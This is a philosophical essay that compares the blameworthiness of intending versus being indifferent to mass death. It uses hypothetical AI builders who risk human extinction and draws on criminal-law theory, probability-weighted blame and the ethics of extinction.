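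So the arithmetic meant to show that intent is worse than indifference implies that the indifferent builder is more blameworthy than the reluctant intender, who gives some weight to the lives he is trying to end. The intender's choice shows only that he values the future he wants more than the people now alive, and he may still value them a great deal.

### The commitment to try again

Showing that reluctant intenders are worse than people who merely don't care requires finding something bad about intending a harm besides how much weight a person gives that harm. The philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention offers a candidate, because he argues that an intention is more than a combination of reasons, beliefs and desires. Antill borrows an illustration in which a person, like the proverbial donkey between two bales of hay, chooses between two equally good options. Her reasons can't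 explain why she picks one of them, since they are equal. But once she has formed an intention she is committed to it, so she will rule out plans that conflict with it and adjust what she does if it seems likely to fail.

Gideon Yaffe applies this to killing. Someone who intends a death is under rational pressure to ignore options that would leave the victim alive, and to find other means if the chosen ones fail. Yaffe thinks being under this pressure is part of the person's lack of concern, and not just evidence of it. Sarch similarly thinks the main difference between intended and foreseen harm is that someone who intends harm is committed to it.

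The standard illustration is a runaway trolley that will kill five people. One man diverts it onto a side track, where it will hit a bystander. Another pushes a bystander in front of it so that the body will stop the trolley. The first man will be relieved if the bystander escapes. As the philosopher Philippa Foot remarked, the driver who switches tracks "does not then leap off and brain him with a crowbar". But the second man will have to drag his bystander back, or the five will die.

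This argument does apply to the reluctant intender. If his system runs for a year and nobody dies, he has failed, and he will have to build a more dangerous system unless he finds another route to the future he wants. He can do this with deep regret, which may be a reason to pity him but won't protect anyone.

It also suggests that people who intend harm are more dangerous, whatever blame they deserve. Antill illustrates the usual reasoning with a fence. A careless driver who cuts across someone's land will go around once a fence makes that easier, while someone who needs to damage the land will climb over the fence.

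But the man at the trolley switch is more considerate than most people who cause a death as a side effect. He is relieved because he cared about the bystander, as the worried risk-taker cares about humanity. The indifferent builder wouldn't feel relieved if his system turned out to be harmless, and he would have no reason to act differently next time. If his next system also has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, he will release it too. He isn't committed to anyone's death, but taking such risks repeatedly can be as deadly as a second deliberate attempt.

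Duff's distinction between attacking people and endangering them avoids some of these difficulties, because it doesn't depend on what anyone would do next. In *Criminalizing Endangerment*, Duff argues that an attack is hostile because the intended harm determines how the attacker acts. What a contract killer or a fraudster does is therefore hostile even if they feel no animus towards the victim. So the reluctant intender's sorrow doesn't make his attack any less hostile.

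The intender thinks the world would be better without us, so he might instead deny that he is attacking anyone, on the grounds that humanity's end isn't a harm. Duff notes that a doctor who carries out voluntary euthanasia may deny attacking her patient for the same reason. But the doctor's patient asked to die, and almost none of the people the intender means to kill have, so he would struggle to show that he does no harm. The reluctant intender can't use this defence, because he agrees that the deaths are terrible.

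Duff concludes that attacks and endangerments are two kinds of wrong, but that doesn't establish which particular wrong is worse. Duff counts slander as an attack, while running a school bus with failing brakes to save money is an endangerment. Those two threaten very different harms, but even where the harm is the same, it takes a further argument to show that every attack is worse than even the most callous endangerment.

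### Two arsonists

The best-known counterexample to such a ranking comes from *The Irrelevance of the Intended to Prima Facie Culpability* (Finkelstein, 1996). A woman burns down her house with a man asleep inside to collect on his life insurance. Another woman burns down her house to collect on the homeowner's policy. She knows that the fire is certain to kill the man asleep inside, and that he would be gone if she waited an hour, but she doesn't wait.

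The woman who wants the life insurance kills purposely, because she can't collect unless the man dies. The woman who won't wait kills only knowingly, since she gains nothing from his death. Yet she seems worse. Finkelstein argues that this is because the killer who needs the death may deeply regret it and place a fairly high value on human life, while the other "would rather kill than suffer a minor inconvenience".

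Simons agrees about the two women but thinks the example doesn't show that intention is irrelevant. The women differ in more than their intentions, because only one of them could have had her money without killing anyone. He therefore changes the second case so that the woman with the homeowner's policy has only one chance to burn the house down, while the man is inside, and she too regrets that he will die. Now neither woman can get her money without a death. Simons still judges the one who kills for the life insurance to be more culpable, and only her aiming at the death is left to explain why.

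His other variation holds callousness constant. It compares the arsonist who runs a 5% risk of killing the sleeper because she won't wait an hour with another who does the same but also deliberately sets the fire where it will terrify him, because she enjoys that. The second arsonist is worse. Simons makes a related point against Alexander and Ferzan with two people who want to kill the same man. Larry shoots at point-blank range. Kim fires her only bullet from across the room because she wants a challenge, and thinks she has a 30% chance of killing him. Simons doubts that Kim is significantly less culpable just because she will probably miss.

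These examples are convincing, and the same comparison can be made with the builders. When two builders regard human lives in the same way, the one who aims at the deaths is more to blame. The intender and the indifferent builder both give human lives no protection, but the intender is worse. The reluctant intender and the worried risk-taker both count the deaths heavily against their plans, but the reluctant intender is worse if their goals are equally good.

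However, a factor can always add something without outweighing everything else. Being a year older adds to a child's expected height, but plenty of nine-year-olds are shorter than some eight-year-olds. Similarly, in Finkelstein's original pair, the life-insurance killer has the worse intention, but the other woman's contempt for the man's life is so extreme that she is worse overall. As Antill describes it, Sarch's defence of double effect is limited to the claim that intending a harm is worse in one respect. Antill replies that the criminal law needs a stronger claim, because its grades of offence mostly don't depend on motive. A statute that ranks every purposeful killer above every reckless one can't be justified by showing only that the purposeful killer is worse when everything else is equal.

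Simons's discussion of bombing suggests how hard it is to compare people whose cases differ in several ways. A pilot must bomb an enemy camp within two hours to save a village of 1,000 people. He expects the bombing to kill 200 children at the school next door. He could wait an hour until they have gone home without harming the mission, but he bombs at once so that he can see more of the World Cup final. Simons considers him clearly worse than a pilot who has to strike immediately, but doesn't think he is worse than a terror bomber, who deliberately kills civilians to frighten the enemy into abandoning its plan to destroy the village. One reason he gives is that terrorising people is an especially evil motive for killing.

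That verdict is open to doubt. The bomber uses terror as a means of saving a thousand lives. The woman who kills for life insurance has a much worse goal, yet Simons accepts that she is less culpable than the woman who won't wait. If a greedy killer can be less culpable than an indifferent one, it is odd that a killer trying to save a village can't be. Whether Simons is right matters for judging the builders, because the reluctant intender is in some ways like the terror bomber. He too kills innocent people for what he sees as a much greater good.

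Simons objects more deeply to measuring blame by weights. He imagines someone explaining how blameworthy the arsonists are by saying that an upstanding citizen gives an innocent person's death a weight of 10,000, the life-insurance killer gives it 100 and the woman who won't wait gives it 10. He finds this tempting but too simple, because a sadistic torturer is among the worst killers even though he wants his victim kept alive.

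This shows that the value someone places on a victim's life can't be the only measure of blame, but it doesn't refute the use of weights more generally. The torturer's victim also has an interest in not suffering, and the torturer counts that suffering in favour of what he does, so he falls short by R + W on that interest. Alexander and Ferzan could give a similar answer, since they add up the risks to all the interests a person threatens and also consider the reasons for running them. Because the torturer aims at pain, his case is at least as strong evidence that aims matter as it is that weights don't.

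Simons is more convincing when he says that blame also depends on what alternatives a person had. Much of the case against the indifferent builder is that he refused cheap precautions that would have made people safer. If no such precautions had been available, he would be more like the arsonist who had only one chance. He might care just as little, but his conduct would show it less clearly.

### Looking for another way

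Antill reverses the argument about commitment. Defenders of the usual ranking ask what would happen if someone moved the victim out of danger, whereas he asks what would happen if someone opened another route to the goal.

He imagines two people trying to reach the same goal by trolley. One values human life, though not enough, and has to push a man onto the track to get there. The other doesn't care about human life and has to drive through a man who is already on the track. If the man on the track moves away, the indifferent driver will hurt nobody, while the reluctant one will still push his victim. If there is instead a longer route that harms no one, the reluctant driver will take it, because he cares enough about human life to accept a detour. The indifferent driver will go straight on and run the man over, because he has no reason to put up with the nuisance of a detour. So which of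 the two does harm depends on which possibility we consider.

Antill calls the reluctant driver's readiness to take the longer route an avoidance commitment. His main evidence that many real killers have one is a 1989 study of killings by women. In it, the criminologists Angela Browne and Kirk Williams found that more than half of the victims were intimate partners. Between 75% and 93% of the women who killed partners said these men had abused them physically or psychologically. Many had seen no other way out, and killings were often linked to a lack of practical help, such as a way to get a divorce without the husband's agreement. Antill stresses that many such women first go to the police, social workers, relatives or shelters, and that some attempt suicide before they kill. He contrasts them with Derek Chauvin, who had other ways of arresting George Floyd and didn't use them.

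The contrast is striking but not a clean test, because the women's victims had often abused them, which reduces the women's blame for other reasons. Antill therefore adds a pair of killers who are both after $10,000. One burns down a house to kill the person inside for the life insurance, after looking for any lawful way to earn the money, even unpleasant work. The other burns down a house for the home insurance, suspects somebody is inside, and can't be bothered to wait until it is empty. Antill finds the desperate killer much less culpable. This is harder to accept than his verdict on the abused women, since the killer has decided that $10,000 is worth a person's life and then made sure the person dies. But he does seem to have something in his favour that the impatient arsonist lacks. The impatient arsonist also seems to have more in common with another of Antill's characters, a professional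 assassin who could easily earn a living some other way but likes the challenge and the flexible hours.

If a government fitted every AI system with a free and reliable off switch, the indifferent builder would leave it alone, but the reluctant intender would have to disable it. If a safe system were possible but took an extra year to build, the indifferent builder wouldn't wait, while the reluctant intender would choose it if it led to the future he wants. So which of them is more dangerous depends on whether protecting people requires the builder to give something up. Antill thinks that offering reluctant wrongdoers an alternative is often easier than protecting everyone from callous ones. That may be true of people who need shelter or a job, but it is much less clear what anyone could offer a man who is convinced that a world without suffering can't include humans.

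One might object that avoidance commitments concern what people *would* do, and that we should blame people for what they did. The same objection applies to tracking, since an intender whose plan succeeds never has to try again. Antill can answer it better than Yaffe can, because there is often evidence of avoidance commitments in what people have already done. The women who went to the police and the shelters had already tried other routes, and Chauvin had already passed up alternatives. A person who succeeds at the first attempt usually leaves much less evidence of what he would have done had he failed.

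Antill argues that avoidance commitments should make some difference to how the law grades offenders, which is hard to deny. Antill also makes the stronger claim that they should mark the main divisions, such as the one between murder and manslaughter, because they matter more to culpability than purpose does. On this view, the indifferent builder would belong in the same broad class as someone who intends the harm, but would be slightly less blameworthy. Antill concedes that an officer who shared Chauvin's callousness and also sought Floyd's death would have been worse.

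Antill also extends the argument to callous people who never notice the danger. Someone who cares so little that the risk doesn't occur to him won't be looking for a safer way either. Antill mentions the scene in *Casablanca* where the petty crook Ugarte says that Rick despises him, and Rick answers that he probably would if he gave him any thought. Alexander and Ferzan disagree. They think that people who aren't aware of a risk can't have weighed it badly, and so aren't culpable for it at all. The two theories therefore lead to opposite conclusions about a builder who never wondered whether his system could kill people, even though both start from how much a person cares about others.

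### Ranking the builders

The table shows how each view would rank the four builders and what assumptions its ranking depends on. None of these writers discusses the builders.

| View | Order, most blameworthy first | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance by evil, and tracking | The two intenders, then the other two | What a person steers towards matters more than how much they care |
| Attack and endangerment | The two intenders, then the indifferent builder, then the worried risk-taker | Hostility outranks lack of concern for the same harm |
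| Weights (R and R + W) | Intender, indifferent builder, then the other two in order of how little they care | Blame depends only on the weight given to the victims |
| Insufficient concern, as a balance of risks and reasons | Intender, usually followed by the indifferent builder, then the other two | Intention matters only as a kind of reason |
| Avoidance commitments | Intender, indifferent builder, reluctant intender, worried risk-taker | Reluctance is genuine and would survive a real cost |
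| Several factors together (Simons) | Intender first and worried risk-taker last, with no fixed order between | Cases need judgement as well as a formula |

Every view makes the intender the most blameworthy or tied for most blameworthy, and none makes the worried risk-taker more blameworthy than the indifferent builder. So the claim that intent makes someone more blameworthy when everything else is equal survives all the objections. It implies that the indifferent builder is less blameworthy than the intender, who has the same lack of concern and also a murderous aim. The difference may be small in some cases, but neither Antill's nor Finkelstein's arguments remove it.

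The claim that *anyone* who intends a harm is worse than anyone who doesn't is much harder to defend. R + W can't support it, because reluctant intenders don't value the harm. Nagel's argument and the tracking argument do apply to reluctant intenders, but they show only that such people have a serious fault. To support the ranking, they need the further premise that structuring your reasoning around someone's death is necessarily a greater failing than giving that death too little weight. Antill himself grants that this isn't wildly implausible. But it implies that the woman who won't wait an hour is better than the woman who kills for life insurance, and even Simons, who defends the importance of intention, doesn't accept that.

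So the indifferent builder can be as blameworthy as a person who intends everyone's death, provided that person is reluctant. Many people will find this absurd, since the reluctant person is deliberately trying to kill more than eight billion people and the builder is just running a business carelessly. Some of that reaction is probably fear, and it is reasonable to be more afraid of someone who will keep trying until he succeeds. Some of it may be a response to his arrogance in thinking he has the right to trade everyone else's life for a better world. That is a real fault, but the indifferent builder may share it, since he also risks everyone's life without asking them, and for a much smaller gain.

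It may also be a mistake to insist on ranking indifference and intent exactly. Simons, crediting Duff, observes that punishment needs a single scale because a court has to turn blame into a fine or a prison sentence. Ordinary blame doesn't need such a scale. If a friend lies to you, you may wonder whether you can ever trust them again, but if they carelessly tell you something false, you may forgive them at once. People could similarly respond to the reluctant intender with horror and to the indifferent builder with contempt, without deciding which of them deserves more blame overall.

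Where a ranking matters, it depends heavily on whether the reluctant intender is as reluctant as he claims. He has an obvious motive for saying he would have taken another route, and saying so commits him to nothing as long as he believes there isn't one. Someone who really saw everyone's death as a terrible loss would have spent years looking for a way for humans and his new minds to live together, asked others to find flaws in his reasoning, and delayed the project while there was any hope of an answer. If he did none of this, he has no more of an avoidance commitment than the assassin does, and he is worse than the indifferent builder on every view in the table that gives them a fixed order.

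## How the number of lives at stake changes the comparison

Each view would rank the four builders in the same order however many people the system could kill, even if it were only one. But the number of lives at stake can change how far apart two builders are in a ranking. When everyone alive might die, whether a builder wanted the deaths or just didn't care about them can seem almost irrelevant.

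This comparison counts people now alive whom a builder believes the system might kill. Philosophers disagree about whether the deaths that actually follow add to the blame. Tiffany (2023), in *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm*, imagines that Villanelle shoots and kills Eve because she wants her dead. If Eve's death makes Villanelle more blameworthy, then Villanelle would have been less blameworthy had the shot not killed Eve, which conflicts with a strong intuition that luck doesn't affect blameworthiness. Simons largely agrees with Alexander and Ferzan that results shouldn't affect punishment. The dispute doesn't matter when comparing builders whose systems have the same results.

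### From one victim to everyone

Antill discusses the weights R and W but doesn't ask what happens to them as the number of victims grows. Extending them to larger numbers of victims is a new step for which he isn't responsible.

Dividing the malicious person's shortfall in concern, R + W, by the indifferent person's, R, gives:

(R + W)/R = 1 + W/R

Suppose one life deserves a weight of 1. If a killer wants his only victim dead as strongly as he ought to want him alive, R and W are both 1. He falls short by 2 and an indifferent killer falls short by 1, so the first killer is twice as bad.

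If everyone may die, R is 8.2 billion. Suppose W, the weight of the intender's wish for a world without people, is 1 million. He then falls short by 8.201 billion and the indifferent builder by 8.2 billion, a difference of about 0.01%. But if his wish grows along with R, so that W is also 8.2 billion, he falls short by 16.4 billion and is again twice as bad as the indifferent builder.

A larger number of victims closes the gap between the intender and the indifferent builder only if the intender's ill will grows more slowly than the number of people he wants to kill. If W is always a tenth of R, he is 10% worse than the builder whether one person may die or everyone may.

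The reluctant intender has no W. If he gives each life 40% of the weight it deserves, he falls short by 60% of R however many lives are at stake, so a larger number doesn't change how he compares with the indifferent builder either.

For an overall judgement of two people, the ratio of their shortfalls seems a better guide than the difference. Someone might object that the difference matters more, since with W at 1 million the intender is worse by a million lives' worth of concern. But suppose two equally callous tyrants kill 8,200 and 8,201 people. The extra death is as terrible as any other, yet nobody would say that the second tyrant is a noticeably worse man.

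### Whether ill will keeps pace

How W grows with the number of lives at stake depends on what the intender wants. A man who hates one rival might release a system that will kill everyone, to be sure of killing him. He wants one death and is indifferent to the rest. He is a murderer in the ordinary sense, but almost all the blame he deserves is for his indifference.

Of the four builders, the intender wants humanity gone. If all he wants is an empty planet, killing half of humanity gains him nothing, and his wish needn't be any stronger if humanity numbers eight billion than if it numbers eight thousand. If he regards each person as a blight, he gains from each death, and W rises with R.

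R is the weight that lives should have in a decision, not a measure of feeling, so W should also be a weight in decisions. W can then grow with the number of lives even if nobody can hate eight billion people, just as nobody can grieve for that many. A fanatic could consistently make twice the sacrifice to kill twice as many people. There may still be a limit to how much fervour can add to the evil of an attitude, since Hurka's theory holds that an attitude is always less good or evil than its object. Wanting a death, however fiercely, would then be less evil than the death itself.

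Strawson's account of resentment gives a reason to think the gap in blame between intent and indifference doesn't shrink as the number of lives at stake grows. Each potential victim can resent the intender for wanting her dead and the indifferent builder for not caring whether she dies. The first attitude is more insulting to her, and the difference is no smaller when billions of others would die too. If blame depends on complaints like hers, intent adds blame for each victim, even if the intender has only one plan.

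Mass killing might also be a different kind of wrong. Public Seminar's *Thought Defying Evil* (2013) quotes a 1946 letter from the philosopher Hannah Arendt to her former teacher Karl Jaspers about the Nazi death camps. She contrasts the people who built them with a man who sets out to murder his old aunt, and suggests that the camps were an organised attempt "to eradicate the concept of a human being". A builder who wants humanity gone comes much closer to such an attempt than one who wants to launch a product, so on this point a larger scale would widen the moral difference between them. But Arendt also thought the killers had not acted "for human reasons", whereas the aunt's murderer presumably does, so personal malice may explain less of a killing as the number of deaths grows.

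### Whether blame keeps rising

The calculation also assumes that a person who falls short by twice as much is twice as blameworthy. Hurka (2010) defends a similar rule for concern in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*. If one person's pain is five times as intense as another's, you should ideally be five times as pained by it. Being only four times as pained is a slight shortfall and not a vice, but a large disproportion is a vice.

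Hurka (2001), in *Vices as Higher-level Evils*, discusses Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Eichmann cared more about minor goods in his own life, such as promotions, than about the suffering of millions. Hurka classes this as only a "vice of disproportion", as ordinary selfishness is, but considers it an immense one because of the scale of the suffering. A builder who puts a month's lead over rivals ahead of everyone's lives has the same kind of vice. The example makes it plausible that blame grows with the stakes, though not that it grows in exact proportion to them.

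Measuring indifference in strict proportion to the number of deaths a person disregards gives harsh results. Suppose someone gives full weight to the first million deaths and none to any beyond that. He would make great sacrifices to prevent a war or a famine. Yet when all 8.2 billion people may die, he disregards 8.199 billion of those deaths, or 99.99%, and so counts as hardly better than a person who cares about nobody. Most people's concern levels off at some point, so almost everyone would count as close to totally indifferent on this measure.

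One alternative is that blame rises ever more slowly as the number of lives at stake grows. Metz and Metz (2022), in *How Much Punishment Is Deserved?*, propose something like this for punishment. On their "asymptotic view", penalties are proportional to the seriousness of the crime up to a point, after which each further increase in seriousness adds less to the penalty. In their illustration, a burglary with a toy gun gets a penalty of 350 and a serious assault gets 1,000, both fully proportional to the crime. Torture adds only 200 to the penalty for assault, and murder adds a further 175.

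They argue that a just penalty must be possible to carry out, and that no state could impose a proportionate penalty on someone who kills tens of thousands of people with a bomb. They also want to avoid barbaric penalties. These are good reasons to limit punishment, but they don't show that the bomber's blameworthiness levels off, since he may be to blame for more than a court can punish.

Metz and Metz have a more relevant argument about praise. Someone who rescues five people from a burning building doesn't seem to deserve a quarter more reward than someone who rescues four. If praise doesn't rise in proportion to the number saved, perhaps blame doesn't rise in proportion to the number endangered. But the two rescuers probably ran similar risks and would each have saved whoever was inside, so the difference in number may be luck, whereas the builders know how many people they are endangering.

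The table shows what would follow from four ways blame might grow with a person's shortfall, assuming that W equals R and the deaths are certain.

| How blame grows with the shortfall | Intending everyone's death, compared with indifference to it | Indifference to everyone's death, compared with indifference to a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 2 times as bad | 8,200 times as bad |
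| With its square root | 1.4 times | 91 times |
| With its logarithm (after adding 1) | 1.03 times | 1.65 times |
| In proportion, up to a ceiling of a million lives | The same | The same |

The more slowly blame rises with the number of deaths, the closer the intender and the indifferent builder are in blame. But killing everyone also becomes closer in blame to killing a million people. Metz and Metz report that the philosopher Shelly Kagan makes a similar objection to slowly rising scales, on which even massive increases in vice would eventually make almost no difference to what a person deserves.

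A ceiling on blame makes the intender and the indifferent builder equally blameworthy, but it also has implausible implications. If the ceiling is set at a million lives, a person who has callously killed a million people could set out to kill everyone else and deserve no more blame. Someone who gives human lives 99% of the weight they deserve would also be as blameworthy as someone who wishes to exterminate humanity, because when everyone may die, the missing 1% amounts to 82 million lives.

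Raising the ceiling to 8.2 billion lives avoids those results and keeps the two builders equal. But if a person wants to kill half of humanity as strongly as he should oppose those deaths, he already falls short by the full 8.2 billion, so he would deserve no extra blame for wanting to kill the other half. It would also be a strange coincidence if blame stopped rising at exactly the number of people who happen to be alive.

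Blame could also level off without narrowing the relative gap between the two builders. According to Metz and Metz, the usual formula for deserved punishment multiplies how wrong the act was by how culpable the person was for it. Suppose intent scores 1 for culpability and extreme indifference scores 0.8. The intender then deserves 25% more punishment for any number of victims, even if wrongness stops rising at a million deaths. This seems more plausible than a ceiling on the shortfall, because how little a person cared and how much was at stake are separate facts. If so, the number of lives at stake makes both builders far more blameworthy but doesn't narrow the relative gap between them.

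The number of lives has a much clearer effect when we compare indifference to everyone's death with intending one death. Someone who intends one death, with W equal to R, falls short by 2, while someone indifferent to everyone's death falls short by 8.2 billion. Even on the logarithmic scale, the indifferent person is about 21 times as bad, so indifference to everyone's survival can be much worse than intending to murder one person. People who think attacks are a different kind of wrong from endangerment may refuse to add them up like this, but they would have to say that no number of lives callously thrown away is as bad as one murder.

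### Adding the odds

So far we have treated the deaths as certain, but the builders believe there is a one-in-ten chance of them. As Simons explains, Alexander and Ferzan's sentencing formula multiplies each harm by the probability the person perceived and adds up the results. If we multiply the shortfalls by perceived probability in the same way, an intender who is sure of success still falls short by 16.4 billion if W equals R. The indifferent builder falls short by 820 million at a 10% risk and by 82 million at 1%.

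The intender is therefore 20 times as bad as the first indifferent builder and 200 times as bad as the second. Only a factor of two comes from his intention, and the rest comes from the difference in odds. If his W is only 1 million, he is still about 10 and 100 times as bad, respectively, so lower odds can make an indifferent builder much less bad than the intender even when so many lives are at stake that intention makes little difference.

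Multiplying by the probability may be too simple, though. A lower chance of killing someone seems to do little to excuse Kim, who fires from across the room for the challenge. For people who aren't trying to kill, Simons borrows the legal scholar Leo Katz's example of a driver speeding to hospital. Knowingly killing one pedestrian to save five passengers is less justifiable than taking a 20% risk of killing one pedestrian to save one passenger, although the ratio of lives saved to expected deaths is five to one in both cases. Simons concludes that knowingly causing a death is disproportionately worse than risking one. By the same reasoning, a 10% risk of killing everyone is less culpable than knowingly killing 820 million people.

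How the risk is spread may matter too. Alexander and Ferzan suggest that it could be acceptable to build a tunnel that will probably kill a few unidentified people, but not if the noise is sure to kill Sam, a neighbour with a rare medical condition who can't be moved. The risk AI builders take falls on everyone and singles nobody out, which is a small point in their favour. But unlike tunnel builders, they can't expect nearly everyone to survive whatever happens.

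On the proportional measure, even with some allowance for certainty, an indifferent builder who believes there is a 1% chance of killing everyone is 41 times as bad as a tyrant who is certain to kill a million people and wants to. The builder falls short by 82 million and the tyrant by 2 million.

### One chance in a billion

This way of comparing blame gives even less plausible results when the odds are smaller. Suppose a customer of an AI company believes that her subscription adds a one-in-a-billion chance that everyone will die, and she doesn't care. That is 8.2 expected deaths. If indifference to one expected death counts as a shortfall of 1 in concern, her shortfall is 8.2. A murderer who wants his victim dead has a shortfall of 2, so she would be about four times as bad. So would an equally callous electrician who wires a data centre. If blame depended only on the stakes, almost anyone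 who knowingly added a tiny risk of extinction and didn't care would be a monster.

Simons finds a milder version of this problem in Alexander and Ferzan's theory, which condemns any unjustified risk, however small. He imagines Franklin, who walks through a crowd only because he hopes that someone will bump into him and get hurt. His walk is a crime under their theory. That result is odd but not alarming, because a tiny chance of a bruise matters little, whereas a tiny chance of 8.2 billion deaths can seem as bad as a massacre.

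One reply is that hardly anyone has such precise beliefs. The customer has no evidence that could distinguish one chance in a billion from zero, and if she has picked a careful company, her money might make the world slightly safer. Since the theory bases blame on the risk people believe they are taking, most customers aren't blameworthy. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't excuse a customer who has done the calculation and believes the result, and it gives people a reason to avoid doing the calculation.

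A different reply appeals to consent. Simons discusses Deborah, who drives carefully but gets only the slightest enjoyment from it. Her driving puts other people at some risk for almost no benefit, yet it seems justifiable if they wouldn't object to it. He thinks either consent or a small social benefit can be enough to justify risks this small.

But consent depends on more than the odds. Simons also notes that people would be much less likely to accept an equally small risk from someone walking around with a gun strapped to her back than from a driver. People mostly accept the risks drivers impose because they drive too, or at least depend on people who do. Many people who could die in an AI disaster have never used AI and may not want it, so it is harder to assume they would consent.

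### Where to draw the line

A more direct solution is to ignore risks below some minimum probability, as the *Model Penal Code* does by requiring a "substantial" risk for recklessness. If the minimum is one in a thousand, the customer's risk is well below it. But a builder who accepts a 1 in 1,001 chance of killing everyone is also below it, even though that risk amounts to about 8.2 million expected deaths.

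A fixed line also gives people a reason to divide up a risk. A builder could release a thousand systems, each with one chance in ten thousand of killing everyone. Each release would fall well below the line, but together they would carry a risk of about 9.5%. Judging the whole series as one course of conduct would put this builder over the line, but it wouldn't solve the problem if a thousand separate companies released one system each.

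Simons would drop the Code's threshold, or at least add a rule against taking even smaller risks for an especially bad reason. He describes a courier who knows there is a 1% chance that his suitcase contains drugs but doesn't look inside, because he wants to stay in the gang and keep making money. Simons thinks this reason could make him about as culpable as a courier who is 90% sure, but that someone who took the same 1% risk out of friendship would be less culpable. A builder who doesn't investigate a 1% risk of disaster because the answer might delay a launch is uncomfortably like the courier who wants to keep making money.

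The line could instead depend on expected deaths, so that large stakes still count. But a threshold of one expected death would excuse someone who points a six-chamber revolver with one bullet at a stranger and pulls the trigger, since that adds only a sixth of an expected death. It would also still condemn the customer, whose subscription adds 8.2 expected deaths.

Discounting small probabilities gradually would avoid a sudden cut-off. If blame were proportional to the square of the probability, one chance in a billion of killing everyone would count for practically nothing, while a 10% risk would count as 82 million deaths. But ten separate 1% risks would count for only a tenth as much as a single 10% risk, so people could still reduce their blame by dividing up a risk.

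It may be better to look at what a person could have done about the danger than to search for the right number. The builder who refuses a month's delay that would cut the risk by one percentage point knows of a definite precaution and could take it. The customer usually has no good reason to think that cancelling would make anyone safer. The drawback is that people with little influence would escape blame, including some who care about nobody, and a customer who knows that cancelling would save 8.2 expected lives would still be blameworthy.

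A 10% or even a 1% risk of killing everyone is too large to dismiss as negligible. Taking a 1% chance of killing one stranger for a trivial reason is already seriously wrong, so any threshold that lets people ignore a 1% risk is too high. The choice of threshold matters more for a builder who sincerely puts the risk at one in a million, which still amounts to 8,200 expected deaths. That risk could be ignored if the threshold were a probability of one in a thousand, but not if it were one expected death.

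## Whether indifference to humanity's survival is always a fault

These comparisons of blame assume that the people a builder endangers deserve concern. Indifference is blameworthy only if its object matters, which is why nobody is at fault for not caring how many pebbles are on a beach. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers who write about extinction use the word "humanity" in many different ways. A person might owe concern to humanity in one sense but not in another, so the question of whether indifference is a fault needs separate answers for the killing of living people, the end of the species and the loss of human control.

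### Killing the living

Indifference to the killing of living people is a fault on nearly every moral view, including those of philosophers who find nothing bad in extinction itself. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns considers four things that could make extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological traumas. As a contractualist, she thinks an act is wrong if people could reasonably object to any principle that allowed it, and she concludes that only the pain, the deaths and the traumas count. People who never exist can't object to a principle, but everyone now alive could object to one that allowed a builder to kill them.

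Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that humanity should engineer its own extinction, but he says that his proposal doesn't involve anyone's suicide or justify forcing extinction on living people. Trisel argues in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts* (2004) that extinction long after our deaths needn't distress us. But he thinks distress would be justified if extinction were coming within months, because it would cut our lives short.

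The main exception is utilitarianism that ranks outcomes by total well-being. *Eigenism* (2026), which opposes this view, compares a billion humans with joyful lives to a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. The AIs' world has the higher total unless each human life contains at least 100,000 times as much well-being as each AI life. A utilitarian might therefore conclude that killing all humans to make room for the AIs was justified. But he would still count every death as a loss and would prefer any plan that produced the same minds without killing. This makes him much more like the reluctant intender than the indifferent builder, who does not weigh the deaths at all.

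A pessimist might say that death benefits people. Trisel quotes Schopenhauer, who suggested that anyone with enough pity for the coming generation would spare it the burden of existence. Trisel replies that if everyone wished they had never been born, there would be many more suicides, and people wouldn't try to live as long as possible. A builder who found his own life miserable would still have no reason to think most other people wanted him to end theirs.

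### Letting the species end

Suppose nobody is killed and people stop having children. Trisel estimates that humanity would die out within 110 to 120 years, the longest that anyone now alive could live. It is much harder to say who would have a complaint in this case.

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, argues that even a utilitarian needn't find fault with indifference to humanity's survival. On his view, a decision matters morally only in how it affects others, and where it affects nobody, "we have no moral material to work on". A child who is never born doesn't miss out on life, because there is no such person. So the happiness a child would have enjoyed is no reason to have the child, though effects on the parents and everyone else still count. Narveson later said his main point was that utilitarians must make people happy but needn't make happy people.

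Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the "intuition of neutrality" and says he shares it. But it is difficult to state consistently. If having a child with a decent life and having the same child with a wonderful life were each exactly as good as having no child, the two lives would have to be equally good. One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that having a child is neither better nor worse than having none, nor exactly as good.

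That version faces what Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, calls Broome's "greediness objection". Imagine three worlds, with made-up scores for how well people's lives go:

- Anna is at 50 and has no child.
- Anna is at 50 and has a child at 10.
- Anna is at 40 and has the same child at 60.

By neutrality, the world with the child at 10 is no worse than the childless one. The world with the child at 60 is better than the one with the child at 10, since the child gains far more than Anna loses, so it can't be worse than the childless world either. Yet Anna is 10 points worse off than in the childless world, and the only other change is the child's existence, which should have made no difference. Neutrality therefore lets the child's existence offset the harm to Anna. A builder could exploit this by claiming that creating enough happy machines cancels out harm to living people,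 even though neutrality was attractive largely because it put existing people first.

Other philosophers reject neutrality altogether. Simon Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek object, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, to the assumption that merely possible people can't be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to exist. If that assumption is false, even a gentle extinction has countless victims, and a builder could be indifferent to them. But we would then need a further argument to explain why a couple who decide against having children don't wrong anybody.

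In her review of Samuel Scheffler's 2018 book *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Hilary Greaves defends a broadly utilitarian reason to care about humanity's survival. She gives 10 million billion as a fairly conservative estimate of how many people will live if humanity avoids early extinction. If so, adding 0.00001% to the chance of imminent extinction means an expected loss of a billion future lives, which she compares to an event that kills a tenth of the population. A one-in-ten chance would mean an expected loss of a million billion future lives, more than a million times the 820 million expected deaths among people now alive. If Greaves is right, someone who is careful about killing but indifferent to the species overlooks nearly all of the expected loss from a risk of extinction.

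A miserable future could contain a greater sum of happiness than a wonderful one if enough people lived in it. The philosopher Owen Clifton, in an abstract published by Queen's University in Canada, objects that utilitarians therefore can't explain why it would be terrible to lose a utopia but not a dystopia.

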